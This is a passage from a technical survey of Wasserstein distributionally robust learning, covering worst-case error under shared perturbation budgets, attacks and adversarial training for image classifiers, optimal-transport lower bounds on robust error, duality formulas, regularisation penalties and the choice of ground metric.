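Under W∞ only the nearest example can reach the boundary, so the error is 10%. Under W1, moving the three nearest examples uses 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.035 of the budget of 0.05. The remaining 0.015 is enough to move 0.0375 of the probability over the distance of 0.4, so the error is 33.75%. Under W2 the budget is 0.05² = 0.0025. Moving the two nearest examples uses 0.00025 + 0.001 = 0.00125 of it. Moving probability over the next distance, 0.2, uses 0.2² = 0.04 per unit, so the remaining 0.00125 is enough to move 0.03125, and the error is 23.125%.

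| Distance to misclassification | Moved under W∞ | Moved under W2 | Moved under W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.125% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.75% |
| 0.8 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case error | 10% | 23.125% | 33.75% |

The W1 adversary leaves about two thirds of the probability where it is, but its longest move is 0.4, eight times the radius. A dual formula confirms that no W1 adversary can do better:

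$$\inf_{t>0}\Bigl\{\varepsilon t+\sum_i w_i\max(0,\,1-t\,d_i)\Bigr\}.$$

Every positive t gives an upper bound on the error. Setting t = 1/0.4 = 2.5 gives a bound of 0.125 + 0.2125 = 0.3375, which is exactly the error the greedy method achieves.

A limit on each input and a limit on the average can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose a second classifier has all ten examples at a distance of 0.06 from the boundary. A per-input attack with radius 0.05 causes no errors, so this classifier ranks above the one in the table. A W1 adversary with the same radius can move 0.05/0.06 of the probability across the boundary, for an error of 83%. The per-input test counts only the examples within the radius, however close the others are.

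Ho-Nguyen and Wright use the knapsack solution to describe which classifier W1 training selects. If the budget is too small to move any correctly classified example fully across the decision boundary, the worst-case error is the training error plus ε/η, where η is the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified example. For a small enough radius, training therefore selects a classifier with the fewest training errors and, among those, the largest margin η. At larger radii, the worst-case error is at most ρ if the share ρ of the data nearest to misclassification is, on average, at least ε/ρ away from it. In the ten-point example, the nearest 33.75% is at an average distance of 0.148, which is 0.05/0.3375. Training at these radii maximizes the average distance over the nearest share. In finance, an average over the worst share of outcomes is called conditional value-at-risk.

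### Attacking neural networks with a shared budget

The distances to misclassification are hard to compute for a neural network, so researchers estimate its robust accuracy by attacking it. The network's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, but if the attack is weak, this bound can be far too high.

In 2023, Bai and colleagues developed what they believe was the first attack designed for a Wasserstein budget. Earlier papers had used Wasserstein balls to motivate training methods but tested the networks with per-image attacks. The new method extends projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest and pulls the result back inside the permitted set. With a W∞ limit and the l∞ norm, the steps are the same length for every image, whereas with a W2 limit, the step length is proportional to the size of the image's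 loss gradient, so more of the budget goes to images whose loss is more sensitive to changes.

The attack also needs a suitable loss, because the usual ones keep rising after the network misclassifies an image, so the attack keeps using budget on that image. The 2023 paper modifies the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss based on the gap between the network's score for the true label and its highest score for another label. The modified loss, ReDLR, stays at zero once the network misclassifies the image.

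The table gives the average accuracy of leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, on CIFAR-10. The radius is 8/255 for the l∞ norm and 0.5 for the l2 norm.

| Norm | Limit on each image (W∞, AutoAttack) | Shared budget (W2, ReDLR) |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 57.66% | 45.46% |
| l2 | 75.78% | 61.69% |

With the l∞ norm, the W2 attack left accuracy at 61.32% with cross-entropy and 79.00% with the unmodified DLR loss, while AutoAttack left it at 57.66%. Because the W2 ball contains the W∞ ball, the true robust accuracy under W2 must be at most 57.66%, so both W2 attacks failed to find the worst case.

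### When the loss ranks classifiers differently from robust error

Cross-entropy can also mislead when someone computes the worst case exactly. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the true label, so it varies among correct predictions as well as among wrong ones. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, ask which losses rank every pair of classifiers in the same order as robust error does, for every data set and every radius. They prove that a loss ℓ does so only if it has the form

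$$\ell(y,\text{scores})=b_y+a\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{the prediction is wrong}],\qquad a>0,$$

where the constant b_y may depend on the label. This rules out cross-entropy, DLR and the logistic, exponential and hinge losses. The result holds for every order from 1 to infinity. The same condition applies to ordinary error with no shift at all, so the mismatch comes from the loss and not from the Wasserstein ball.

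A second theorem shows that, at any positive radius, there is a data set on which a classifier with a robust error near 100% has a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one with a robust error of zero.

An example with two labels follows the construction in the proof. All the data are at one point, and a W1 adversary can move at most 90% of the probability to a second point. Classifier A gives the true label a probability of 51% everywhere. It is never wrong, and its cross-entropy is always −log 0.51, or 0.673. Classifier B gives the true label 99.9% everywhere except at the second point, where it gives 49%. The adversary can make B wrong on 90% of the data, but B's worst-case cross-entropy is 0.9 × 0.713 + 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.642. B has the lower worst-case loss because it is very confident on the remaining 10% and only narrowly wrong on the rest.

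The theorems prove that such reversals exist but not that they are common. Le and colleagues compared a reference CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the full test set. One of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the reference network at every order they tried. The researchers also produced complete reversals, with errors of 0% and 100%, but only on single images chosen to produce them.

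### Splitting the search from the budget

Le and colleagues build an attack that follows the knapsack solution more closely. For each correctly classified image, it takes small steps towards each of the strongest rival labels until the network's prediction changes. It then bisects between the last correctly classified point and the first misclassified one to find a misclassified point close to the decision boundary. A linear program then computes how much of each image's probability to move to the misclassified points, subject to the shared budget. The search can use any loss, while the linear program maximises classification error directly.

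The search may find distances longer than the true ones, so the result is still only an upper limit on robust accuracy. For each data set, the table shows the lowest accuracy that any tested attack reached on one ResNet-18, a fairly small network. The norm is l∞, with a radius of 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Data set | No attack | W∞ | W2 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
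| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

Larger networks did better but lost accuracy in the same order. The largest CIFAR-10 network was 93.68% accurate without an attack, 73.82% under W∞, 42.57% under W2 and 28.53% under W1. Part of this fall is expected because, at a fixed radius, the ball grows as the Wasserstein order decreases. The figures do not show that an average change of 8/255 is a realistic threat, and an attacker who submits a single image has no other images to save budget on.

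The study covers ten CIFAR-10 networks, four CIFAR-100 networks and four ImageNet networks. Under W2, the new search left average accuracies of 29.52%, 9.08% and 17.71% on the three data sets, 4 to 7 percentage points below the best of four alternative searches. Under W1, it left 17.97%, 2.80% and 8.84%, and an alternative did better only on CIFAR-100, at 2.43%. This is probably because the new search goes no farther than four times the radius from each image, while a W1 adversary may still have budget for longer moves once the nearby images have moved.

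On the three ResNet-18 networks, the 2023 attack left accuracies of 46.71%, 14.52% and 15.26% under W2. Using the same attack to supply candidates for the linear program lowered these to 31.42%, 8.14% and 8.29%. Only part of this drop comes from better use of the budget, because the newer procedure also searches at a larger radius and refines the errors it finds. Across the four alternative searches, the refinement alone lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points under W1 and W2. Under W∞, where inputs do not share a budget, the linear program changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points.

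### Training against the average budget

*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) modifies TRADES, an existing training method that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when a network's predictions differ between an original image and its attacked version. The new method replaces the per-image attack in this penalty with the W2 attack.

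A shared budget is hard to apply to neural networks because they train on small batches, and each batch's share depends on all the other images. The 2025 method estimates the typical gradient size from a tenth of the training set and gives each batch a budget in proportion to its own gradients. It uses ReDLR to find the attack and cross-entropy to update the network, because ReDLR is flat on wrong predictions and so provides no gradient for correcting them.

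The experiments fine-tuned five networks that were already robust to per-image attacks, using only CIFAR-10 images and at most 20 passes through the data. Accuracy under W2 rose for all five, by 1.15 to 9.66 points. Accuracy under per-image attacks rose by 2 to 3 points for the two networks originally trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three that had used extra data. Accuracy on unaltered images fell for all five, by 1.0 to 3.6 points.

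These gains need retesting because the study measured them with the weaker 2023 attack. Before fine-tuning, two of the five networks had W2 accuracies of 53.16% and 52.14% under that attack, but only 35.17% and 34.73% under the later attack by Le and colleagues. This difference of about 18 points is larger than any of the gains. Fine-tuning may also have taught the networks to resist only the 2023 attack.

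### Errors that no classifier can avoid

Optimal transport also gives a lower limit on the error of every possible classifier under per-input attacks. Here the transport runs between the two classes, not from the training data to shifted data. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, consider two equally common classes whose inputs follow the distributions q₀ and q₁. If an attacker can move each input by at most ε, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve is

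$$\tfrac12\bigl(1-D_\varepsilon\bigr),\qquad D_\varepsilon=\min_{\pi}\ \Pr_{\pi}\bigl[\lVert X_0-X_1\rVert>2\varepsilon\bigr],$$

where π ranges over all couplings of q₀ and q₁.

If two inputs from different classes are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. A classifier must give that point a single label, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. When the two classes are paired up completely, the error is therefore at least half the share of pairs that are this close, and the pairing with the most close pairs gives the strongest bound. By duality, some classifier attains this strongest bound. If only some classifiers are allowed, such as linear ones, the formula still gives a lower bound.

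When ε = 0, the formula contains the total variation distance and gives the minimum error without an attacker. Pydi and Jog prove the formula more simply and show that the minimum error reaches 50% exactly when the W∞ distance between the classes is at most 2ε. They also derive weaker bounds from W_r distances between the classes, but find that these are often too loose to be useful.

For example, suppose the classes follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means −1 and +1. Without an attacker, the best classifier puts its threshold at 0, and its error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1, or 15.9%. Now suppose an attacker can move each input by up to 0.5. An input from the upper class ends up on the wrong side if it starts at or below 0.5, half a standard deviation below its mean, which happens with probability 30.9%. No other classifier can do better, because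 the attacker can shift both classes inwards by 0.5, to means of −0.5 and +0.5, and the lowest possible error on the shifted classes is also 30.9%. With a limit of 1, the shifted classes coincide and the minimum error is 50%.

A W1 adversary with an average budget of 0.5 does much more damage to the same threshold classifier. By the knapsack argument, the adversary moves every correctly classified input within about 1.64 of the threshold to the other side, which raises the error to about 74%. Always predicting the same class would be wrong only half the time, so the best classifier against a per-input attacker can be a bad choice against an attacker with an average budget.

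Pydi and Jog also show that an average budget can raise the minimum error itself. In their example, inputs from one class always equal 0, and inputs from the other are uniform between 0 and 1. With a radius of 1/4, a per-input attacker can make half of the pairs indistinguishable, so the minimum error is 25%. A W1 adversary can make both classes uniform between 0 and 1/2, with an average move of 1/4 in each class, and so force an error of 50%. (Their paper uses a radius of 3/4, but at that radius their own theorem gives 50% for the per-input attacker as well.)

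The norm can matter as much as the order. Suppose each input has one strong feature with mean −1 or +1, depending on the class, and 100 weak features with mean −0.2 or +0.2, all independent with variance 1. The lowest error without an attacker is 1.3%, mostly because of the weak features. The solution that Bhagoji and colleagues derive for normal distributions implies that an l2 limit of 0.2 raises this only to 2.1%. An l∞ limit of 0.2 lets the attacker erase all the weak features at once, which raises the minimum error to 21.2%. The best classifier then relies on the strong feature alone, so its error on unaltered inputs rises from 1.3% to 15.9%.

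To compute the bound for real images, Bhagoji and colleagues matched individual images from two classes, using 2,000 training images per class from CIFAR-10 and from the small greyscale images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Robustly trained networks made more errors than the bound requires, and the gap widened as the l2 limit grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Pydi and Jog found that for two CIFAR-10 classes the bound stays at zero up to an l∞ limit of 40/255, five times the usual test radius of 8/255. Overlap between the sampled images therefore cannot explain the errors that today's networks make at the usual radius.

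A bound of zero on a finite sample does not prove that a robust classifier exists for new images, because the source distribution may contain close pairs that the sample lacks. To allow for this, Pydi and Jog put a normal distribution around each image. At an l2 limit of 3, the bound for the two CIFAR-10 classes rose from zero to 25% when the standard deviation was half the average distance between the classes' images. The bound therefore depends heavily on what one assumes about the images between the samples. It does not cover how many examples a learner needs to approach the minimum error.

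## How the worst-case loss is computed, and when it becomes a penalty

The knapsack method finds the worst case for the 0-1 loss. With other losses, the adversary also has to decide how far to move each example, and the Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions. A duality theorem reduces this search to choosing a single number. For some models, the worst-case loss is then the training loss plus a familiar penalty.

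### A price for transport

Let z₁, …, z_N be training examples with equal weights. For a fixed model θ, the worst-case loss over a W1 ball of radius ε is

$$\sup_{p\,:\,W_1(p,q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_p\,\ell(\theta,z)=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Bigl\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_{z}\bigl[\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

For a given penalty λ per unit of transport, each example moves to the point where the loss minus λ times the distance moved is highest. This maximization can be done separately for each example.

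Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Take any price λ ≥ 0 and any distribution p in the ball, and let X and Y be the origin and destination of a random unit of probability under the cheapest plan from q to p. Adding and subtracting the cost of transport gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\theta,Y)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\theta,Y)-\lambda\,d(Y,X)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,d(Y,X).$$

The last term is at most λε, because the average distance is at most ε. The origin X is equally likely to be any training example, and when X = zᵢ, the expression in square brackets is at most its supremum over all destinations z. The expected loss under p is therefore at most the expression in braces in the duality formula. This holds for every p in the ball and every λ, so the worst-case loss is at most the minimum over λ.

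The harder part of the proof is showing that the bound is tight, which Gao and Kleywegt do by constructing distributions whose losses come arbitrarily close to it. When the multiplier on the distance constraint is set to minimise the bound, an example may have several equally good destinations, some near and some far. Choosing the near ones moves examples an average distance of at most ε and choosing the far ones moves them at least ε, so a mixture of the two moves them exactly ε. When the best destinations go to infinity, the construction approaches the bound without reaching it. The theorem needs only a mild continuity condition on the loss and holds for any ground metric and any nominal distribution. For a Wasserstein distance of order r, dʳ and εʳ replace d and ε.

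The minimising λ is also the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the radius. For the shop that keeps 2 units in stock and never has a demand above 10, λ is 1 up to a radius of 4, because the adversary can move demand upwards from 2 and raise the loss by one euro per unit of distance. At a radius of 4, all of this demand has reached 10. The adversary then has to move demand from 1 to 10, which raises the loss by 8 euros over a distance of 9, so λ falls to 8/9. Beyond a radius of 8.5, all demand is at 10 and λ is zero.

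For the 0-1 loss, the supremum is max(0, 1 − λdᵢ), and the duality formula becomes the dual of the knapsack problem.

### The worst-case distribution

Gao and Kleywegt also show that if any distribution attains the worst case, there is one that moves every example as a whole to one of its best destinations, except that at most one example splits between two. This distribution therefore has at most N + 1 points. Suppose the shop's records cover ten days, five with a demand of 1 and five with a demand of 2. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move one whole day from 2 to 3, or split a day with a demand of 2 and move an eighth of its weight to 10.

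A worst-case distribution may not exist. Suppose the shop stocks 3 units and demand has no upper limit. Moving a small share of the probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 2 + R raises the loss on that share by R − 1 over a distance of R. The gain per unit of distance approaches one euro as R grows but never reaches it. The worst-case loss at a radius of 0.1 is therefore 0.1 euros, but every distribution in the ball has a lower loss.

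The structure also links Wasserstein balls to classical robust optimization. In the simpler, classical problem, each example is replaced with K copies, and the adversary can move whole copies within a shared budget. Gao and Kleywegt prove that, if the loss grows at most linearly with distance, the worst-case loss in this problem approaches that over the Wasserstein ball as K increases.

Computing the worst case still requires maximizing over z for each example. Earlier methods used global optimization, which was slow and could miss the optimum. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) showed that a convex program suffices when the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Each function stays concave after the distance is subtracted, so it is easy to maximize separately. If the functions are linear and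 the ground metric is the l1 or l∞ norm, the whole problem is a linear program.

### The Lipschitz penalty

The duality formula also yields the earlier bound for a loss with Lipschitz constant L. At a price of λ = L, moving an example never pays, so every supremum equals the loss at the original example:

$$\sup_{p\,:\,W_1(p,q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_p\,\ell(\theta,z)\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(\theta,z_i)+\varepsilon L.$$

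The bound is exact if the adversary can use the whole budget on moves that raise the loss by L per unit of distance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) gives two such conditions. In the first, the loss keeps rising at an average rate of L out to infinity. In the second, the loss rises at that average rate between a data point and some destination at least a fixed distance away, and the radius must also be small enough for such moves to use up the budget. With 2 units in stock and a demand limit of 10, the shop's bound is exact up to a radius of 4. At a radius of 5, the bound is 5 euros, but the true worst case is 4.89.

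A limited range can make the bound too high even for a small radius. If the shop stocks 3 units and demand cannot exceed 10, the most damaging move is from 2 to 10, which raises the loss by 7 over a distance of 8. The worst-case loss at a radius of 0.1 is then 0.0875, while the bound is 0.1.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes the conditions for an exact penalty as somewhat strong. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, use a weaker version of the Lipschitz property to bound the worst-case loss above and below. They also give sufficient conditions for the worst-case loss to equal the penalised loss, and apply them to regression, classification and risk measures.

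### Linear classifiers and the dual norm

A linear classifier gives an input x the score ⟨w, x⟩ and predicts the sign of the score. Its margin on an example with label y = ±1 is m = y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the prediction is right. Two common losses are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). Both rise by at most 1 for each unit the margin falls.

Suppose labels cannot change, and the ground metric is a norm on the inputs. The dual norm ‖w‖_* is the largest change in the score that a move of length one can cause:

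$$\lVert w\rVert_*=\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le1}\langle w,\Delta\rangle.$$

The Lipschitz constant of either loss is therefore at most ‖w‖_*. If inputs are unbounded, an adversary can keep lowering the margin, and the loss rises at a rate that reaches or approaches this constant. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove that robust training is then exactly

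$$\min_w\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h\bigl(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\bigr)+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*,$$

where h is the hinge or logistic loss. The ground metric determines the type of penalty, and the radius determines its strength. The table shows the dual norm for a classifier with weights w = (3, −4).

| Length of a move Δ in the ground metric | Dual norm | Value for w = (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ norm | l1 norm, $\sum_j\lvert w_j\rvert$ | 7 |
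| l2 norm | l2 norm | 5 |
| l1 norm | l∞ norm, $\max_j\lvert w_j\rvert$ | 4 |
| $\sqrt{\Delta^{\top}M\Delta}$ with M = diag(4, 1) | $\sqrt{w^{\top}M^{-1}w}$ | 4.27 |

An l∞ ground norm measures a move by the largest change in any one feature, so the adversary can change every feature by that amount, and every weight adds to the penalty. This gives the l1 penalty used in the Lasso, a popular regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero. An l1 ground norm adds up the changes across features, so the adversary puts the whole move into the feature with the largest weight.

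The last row follows from the change of variables u = M^(1/2)Δ. The length of a move is then the l2 norm of u, and the change in the score is ⟨M^(−1/2)w, u⟩. The dual norm is therefore the l2 norm of M^(−1/2)w, which equals √(wᵀM⁻¹w). With M = diag(4, 1), a move in the first feature is twice as long as under the l2 norm, so that feature's weight of 3 counts as only 1.5.

*Conditional Risk Minimization with Side Information* (2025) restates a theorem by Qinyu Wu, Jonathan Li and Tiantian Mao that extends the penalty to any convex Lipschitz loss of a linear score and to examples with unequal weights. The theorem covers W1. For Wasserstein distances of higher order, Wu, Li and Mao's reductions hold only for certain losses.

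The result gives a reason for a penalty that many users add simply because it works. However, the worst-case distributions behind it can be odd. In the general proof, a vanishing share of one example moves towards infinity while all the other data stay in place. When inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, the penalty is only an upper bound on the extra loss.

The hinge loss does not always need such extreme distributions. If some training example has a margin below 1, the adversary can move that whole example a finite distance and raise its loss by the full ‖w‖_* per unit of distance. This argument does not apply to the logistic loss, which reaches its steepest slope only in the limit.

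### When labels can change

The ordinary penalty assumes that every label is correct. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and his co-authors consider this untenable in most applications and let the adversary change a label at a cost of κ:

$$d\bigl((x,y),(x',y')\bigr)=\lVert x-x'\rVert+\kappa\cdot\mathbf 1[y\ne y'].$$

With margins mᵢ = yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩, the worst-case loss of a linear classifier becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge\lVert w\rVert_*}\Bigl\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max\bigl[h(m_i),\ h(-m_i)-\kappa\lambda\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

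Flipping a label reverses the sign of the margin, which raises the logistic loss by exactly mᵢ, or mᵢ/κ per unit of budget. Moving inputs raises the loss by at most ‖w‖_* per unit, so flipping is more effective when mᵢ/‖w‖_* > κ. This ratio is the example's distance from the decision boundary, so the adversary flips the labels of correctly classified examples more than κ from the boundary.

The ten correctly classified examples from the knapsack problem lie at distances from 0.05 to 4 from the boundary. If ‖w‖_* = 1, κ = 2 and ε = 0.2, moving inputs can raise the average logistic loss by at most 0.2. Flipping the label of the example at distance 4 uses the entire budget, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and raises the average loss by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The adversary now starts with the examples farthest from the boundary, because the logistic loss is highest for confident mistakes, whereas it started with the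 nearest ones under the 0-1 loss with fixed labels. A finite κ therefore penalises excessive confidence, even on examples the classifier gets right.

As κ grows, the adversary stops gaining from label flips and the ordinary penalty returns. In regression, where changing an output by one unit adds κ to the ground distance, the penalty for a loss with slope 1 becomes ε·max(‖w‖_*, 1/κ). When ‖w‖_* is below 1/κ, the penalty doesn't depend on w, because the adversary does best by changing outputs.

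### Absolute loss and a penalty that changes nothing

A penalty affects training only if it differs between models. In the newsvendor problem, the loss |x − z| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the demand z, whatever the stock level x. If demand has no upper limit, the adversary can always gain at a rate that approaches 1, so the worst-case loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\lvert x-z_i\rvert+\varepsilon.$$

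The extra term does not depend on x, so the robust seller orders the median of past demand, as ERM would, whatever the radius. The radius only raises the worst-case cost the seller should expect. It also leaves the order unchanged if a unit of unmet demand costs more than an unsold unit, because the Lipschitz constant is then the higher of the two costs for every order. In the bounded newsvendor test, the order can change only if the radius is large enough to move demand to its limits.

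Using a higher-order Wasserstein distance does not help if every recorded demand has room to move. The adversary can then shift each demand by ε away from x, which even the W∞ ball allows. This raises the average loss by ε, the most that W1 permits. In the linear classifier, by contrast, the Lipschitz constant depends on the weights, so the learner can reduce the penalty by choosing smaller weights.

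### Squared loss and an infinite worst case

With squared loss and an unbounded range, the W1 worst case is infinite at every positive radius. Suppose a prediction is off by a, and the adversary moves a small amount of probability, ε/R, a distance of R in the direction that increases the error. The move uses (ε/R) × R = ε, the whole budget, and raises the expected loss by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{R}\bigl[(a+R)^2-a^2\bigr]=\varepsilon(R+2a).$$

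This grows without limit as R increases. In the duality formula, every supremum is infinite for any multiplier on the distance, because the squared loss eventually outgrows any multiple of the distance. The only exception is a model whose predictions don't depend on anything the adversary can change.

Gao and Kleywegt turn this into a rule for choosing the order r. If the loss grows faster than dʳ, the worst case over a W_r ball is infinite, so squared loss needs an order of at least 2. An analyst who wants to keep W1 can instead use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. A bounded range also makes the W1 worst case finite, but the size of that worst case then depends heavily on the limits the analyst sets.

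For linear regression with fixed outputs, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, derive the exact worst case for every order r from 2 upwards. For a finite order, it is

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\bigl(\lvert\langle w,x_i\rangle-y_i\rvert+t_i\lVert w\rVert_*\bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N t_i^{\,r}\le\varepsilon^r.$$

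Each tᵢ is the distance that the adversary moves input i. For W∞, every input moves by ε, which is standard adversarial training. For W2, the best plan moves each input in proportion to its current error, and the worst case is

$$\Bigl(\sqrt{\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i(\langle w,x_i\rangle-y_i)^2}+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*\Bigr)^2.$$

With an l∞ ground norm, minimising this expression gives the square-root Lasso, which statisticians already used. Adversarial training and the square-root Lasso are therefore opposite extremes of the same family of methods.

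Suppose a model makes errors of 1 and 3 on two examples, and ε‖w‖_* = 0.5. The ordinary mean squared error is 5. Under W∞, both errors grow by 0.5, and the mean squared error rises to 7.25. Under W2, the smaller error grows by 0.22 and the larger by 0.67, and the mean squared error rises to 7.49.

Stefansson and his co-authors also show that above a certain radius, the best model sets all its weights to zero, so its predictions don't depend on the inputs. They then consider the case where there are more features than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, so many models fit the training data perfectly. In that case, a sufficiently small radius selects the one with the smallest dual norm.

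### Neural networks at a fixed price

For a neural network, the loss is a complicated function of the input, and finding the best destination for even one example can be intractable. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proposed fixing the price λ in advance instead of the radius. With squared l2 distance as the transport cost, training minimises

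$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_z\bigl[\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\lVert z-z_i\rVert_2^2\bigr].$$

Each training step draws an example, uses gradient ascent to move its input to where the expression in brackets is as high as possible, and then updates the network on the moved example as usual. This differs from standard adversarial training only in that it limits the move with a penalty that grows with distance, rather than with a fixed maximum distance.

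The method depends on the smoothness of the loss. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most S per unit of distance. If λ is above S/2, the quadratic cost bends the expression down more sharply than the loss can bend it up, so the expression has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly. Training approaches a stationary point at the same rate as stochastic gradient methods do on ordinary non-convex problems. In their implementation, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training methods.

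The easy half of the duality theorem also guarantees that, for any W2 radius ε, the worst-case loss around the training data is at most λε² plus the average minimised in training. Sinha and colleagues add a term for sampling error to bound the worst-case loss around the true source distribution.

The bound for the training data is exact at the radius ε̂, where ε̂² is the average squared distance that the examples move at the end of training. The moved examples form a distribution within W2 distance ε̂ of the data, and their average loss equals the bound.

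The certificate bounds the average loss for every distribution in a W2 ball. It does not bound the error rate, and examples from Le and colleagues show that a classifier can have a low worst-case cross-entropy and a high robust error. The certificate also requires the true peak for every example. If gradient ascent stops at a lower one, the computed average is too small and the bound may be false. ReLU networks are not smooth, and finding the worst move for them is NP-hard. Sinha and his colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations and claim guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness.

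Even that may be optimistic for large networks. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, argue that if the penalty λ is high enough to guarantee a single peak, the adversary can barely move the examples. If g is the size of the loss gradient at an example, the adversary can move that example at most g/(2λ − S). With g = 1, S = 1,000 and λ = 1,000, the limit is 0.001, and training is close to ERM. The real S is hard to compute for a neural network. Upper bounds on a simpler quantity, the network's Lipschitz constant, already reach about a million for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier.

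### Approximations and better searches

For a small radius ε, a first-order approximation can replace the search for a maximum. If each input moves only slightly, the loss changes by roughly the gradient times the move. The worst-case increase is then about ε times the root mean square of the gradients' dual norms under W2, and about ε times their average under W∞. The W2 training method by Bai and colleagues uses an approximation of this kind. It requires a Lipschitz loss, a weaker condition than the smoothness Sinha and colleagues assume, but it does not give a certificate at a fixed radius.

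Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also keep the penalty weight fixed, but set it low enough that the adversary is strong, and accept that the problem then has many local maxima. They show that running gradient ascent on each point separately can move the points farther than necessary. In their two-dimensional example, one point moves from (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and another from (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). Swapping the two destinations leaves the total loss unchanged but reduces the total squared distance from 36.6 to 28.0. In an optimal attack, no such swap can reduce the total squared distance.

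One of their remedies, multi-start particle ascent, lets each example in a training batch move to any destination another example has found and continue the ascent from there. They prove that this approaches the exact worst case as the batch grows, for any positive penalty coefficient. For images with thousands of pixels, the required batch is probably far too large to be practical. The other trains a second network to choose the moves as the gradient of a convex function, which rules out wasteful assignments.

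They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and an l2 limit of 0.5 on each image.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.12% | 0.20% | not given |
| Fixed limit on each image | 90.05% | 50.26% | 659 |
| Fixed price, separate ascent | 90.08% | 48.86% | 1,320 |
| Fixed price, multi-start ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 3,612 |
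| Fixed price, convex-function network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 4,037 |

Both remedies improved accuracy with and without an attack, but took roughly three times as long to run as separate ascent. It is less clear that the gains came from avoiding wasted transport, because a rival method in the same experiment wasted about seven times as much transport as separate ascent yet was slightly more accurate under attack (50.37%). The attack also set a separate limit on the change to each image, so the test does not measure how close either method comes to the worst case over a Wasserstein ball.

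## Choosing the ground metric for ordered, spatial and labelled data

The formulas for the worst-case loss assume that the ground metric has already been chosen. If it is chosen badly, even an exact solution to the robust problem can protect against the wrong distribution shifts.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for a transport neighbourhood rests on three premises:

1. Distance tracks plausibility. The farther a change moves an outcome, the less likely the change is.
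2. Real moves are small. The target data differ from the source data by moves that are short on average.
3. Loss changes gradually. Outcomes that are close together have similar losses.

If the ground metric assigns larger distances to less plausible changes, and real shifts are small, a ball of modest radius contains the likely shifts and excludes the absurd ones. If the loss also changes gradually with distance, the worst-case loss in the ball is only a little above the training loss, so training for the worst case reduces accuracy on ordinary data only slightly.

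A W1 ball still allows a tiny share of the probability to be moved to an absurd outcome, but this is a serious problem only for losses that grow faster than distance, such as squared loss.

Assuming that moves are small can make sense even when no data point has moved, for instance when a clinic takes on new patients, because a transport plan does not have to describe what happened to anyone. W1 is the smallest average distance over all transport plans, so it cannot exceed the average distance that the data really moved. If a new scanner changes every reading by at most 1 unit, the target distribution lies within a radius of 1, even if the plan with the smallest average distance pairs up the wrong patients. When the mix of two very different groups changes, however, every plan has to move some data a long way, and a ball that reweights the groups fits better.

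A loss with thresholds does not change gradually. The 0-1 loss, for example, jumps at the decision boundary, so the argument works for it only if little of the data lies near that boundary.

### Ratings, ages and doses

Ages satisfy all three premises well. If every patient at a second clinic is a year older than a matching patient at the first, W1 is one year, whatever the ages are. A one-year difference between clinics is likely, a forty-year difference is unlikely, and most health risks change gradually with age.

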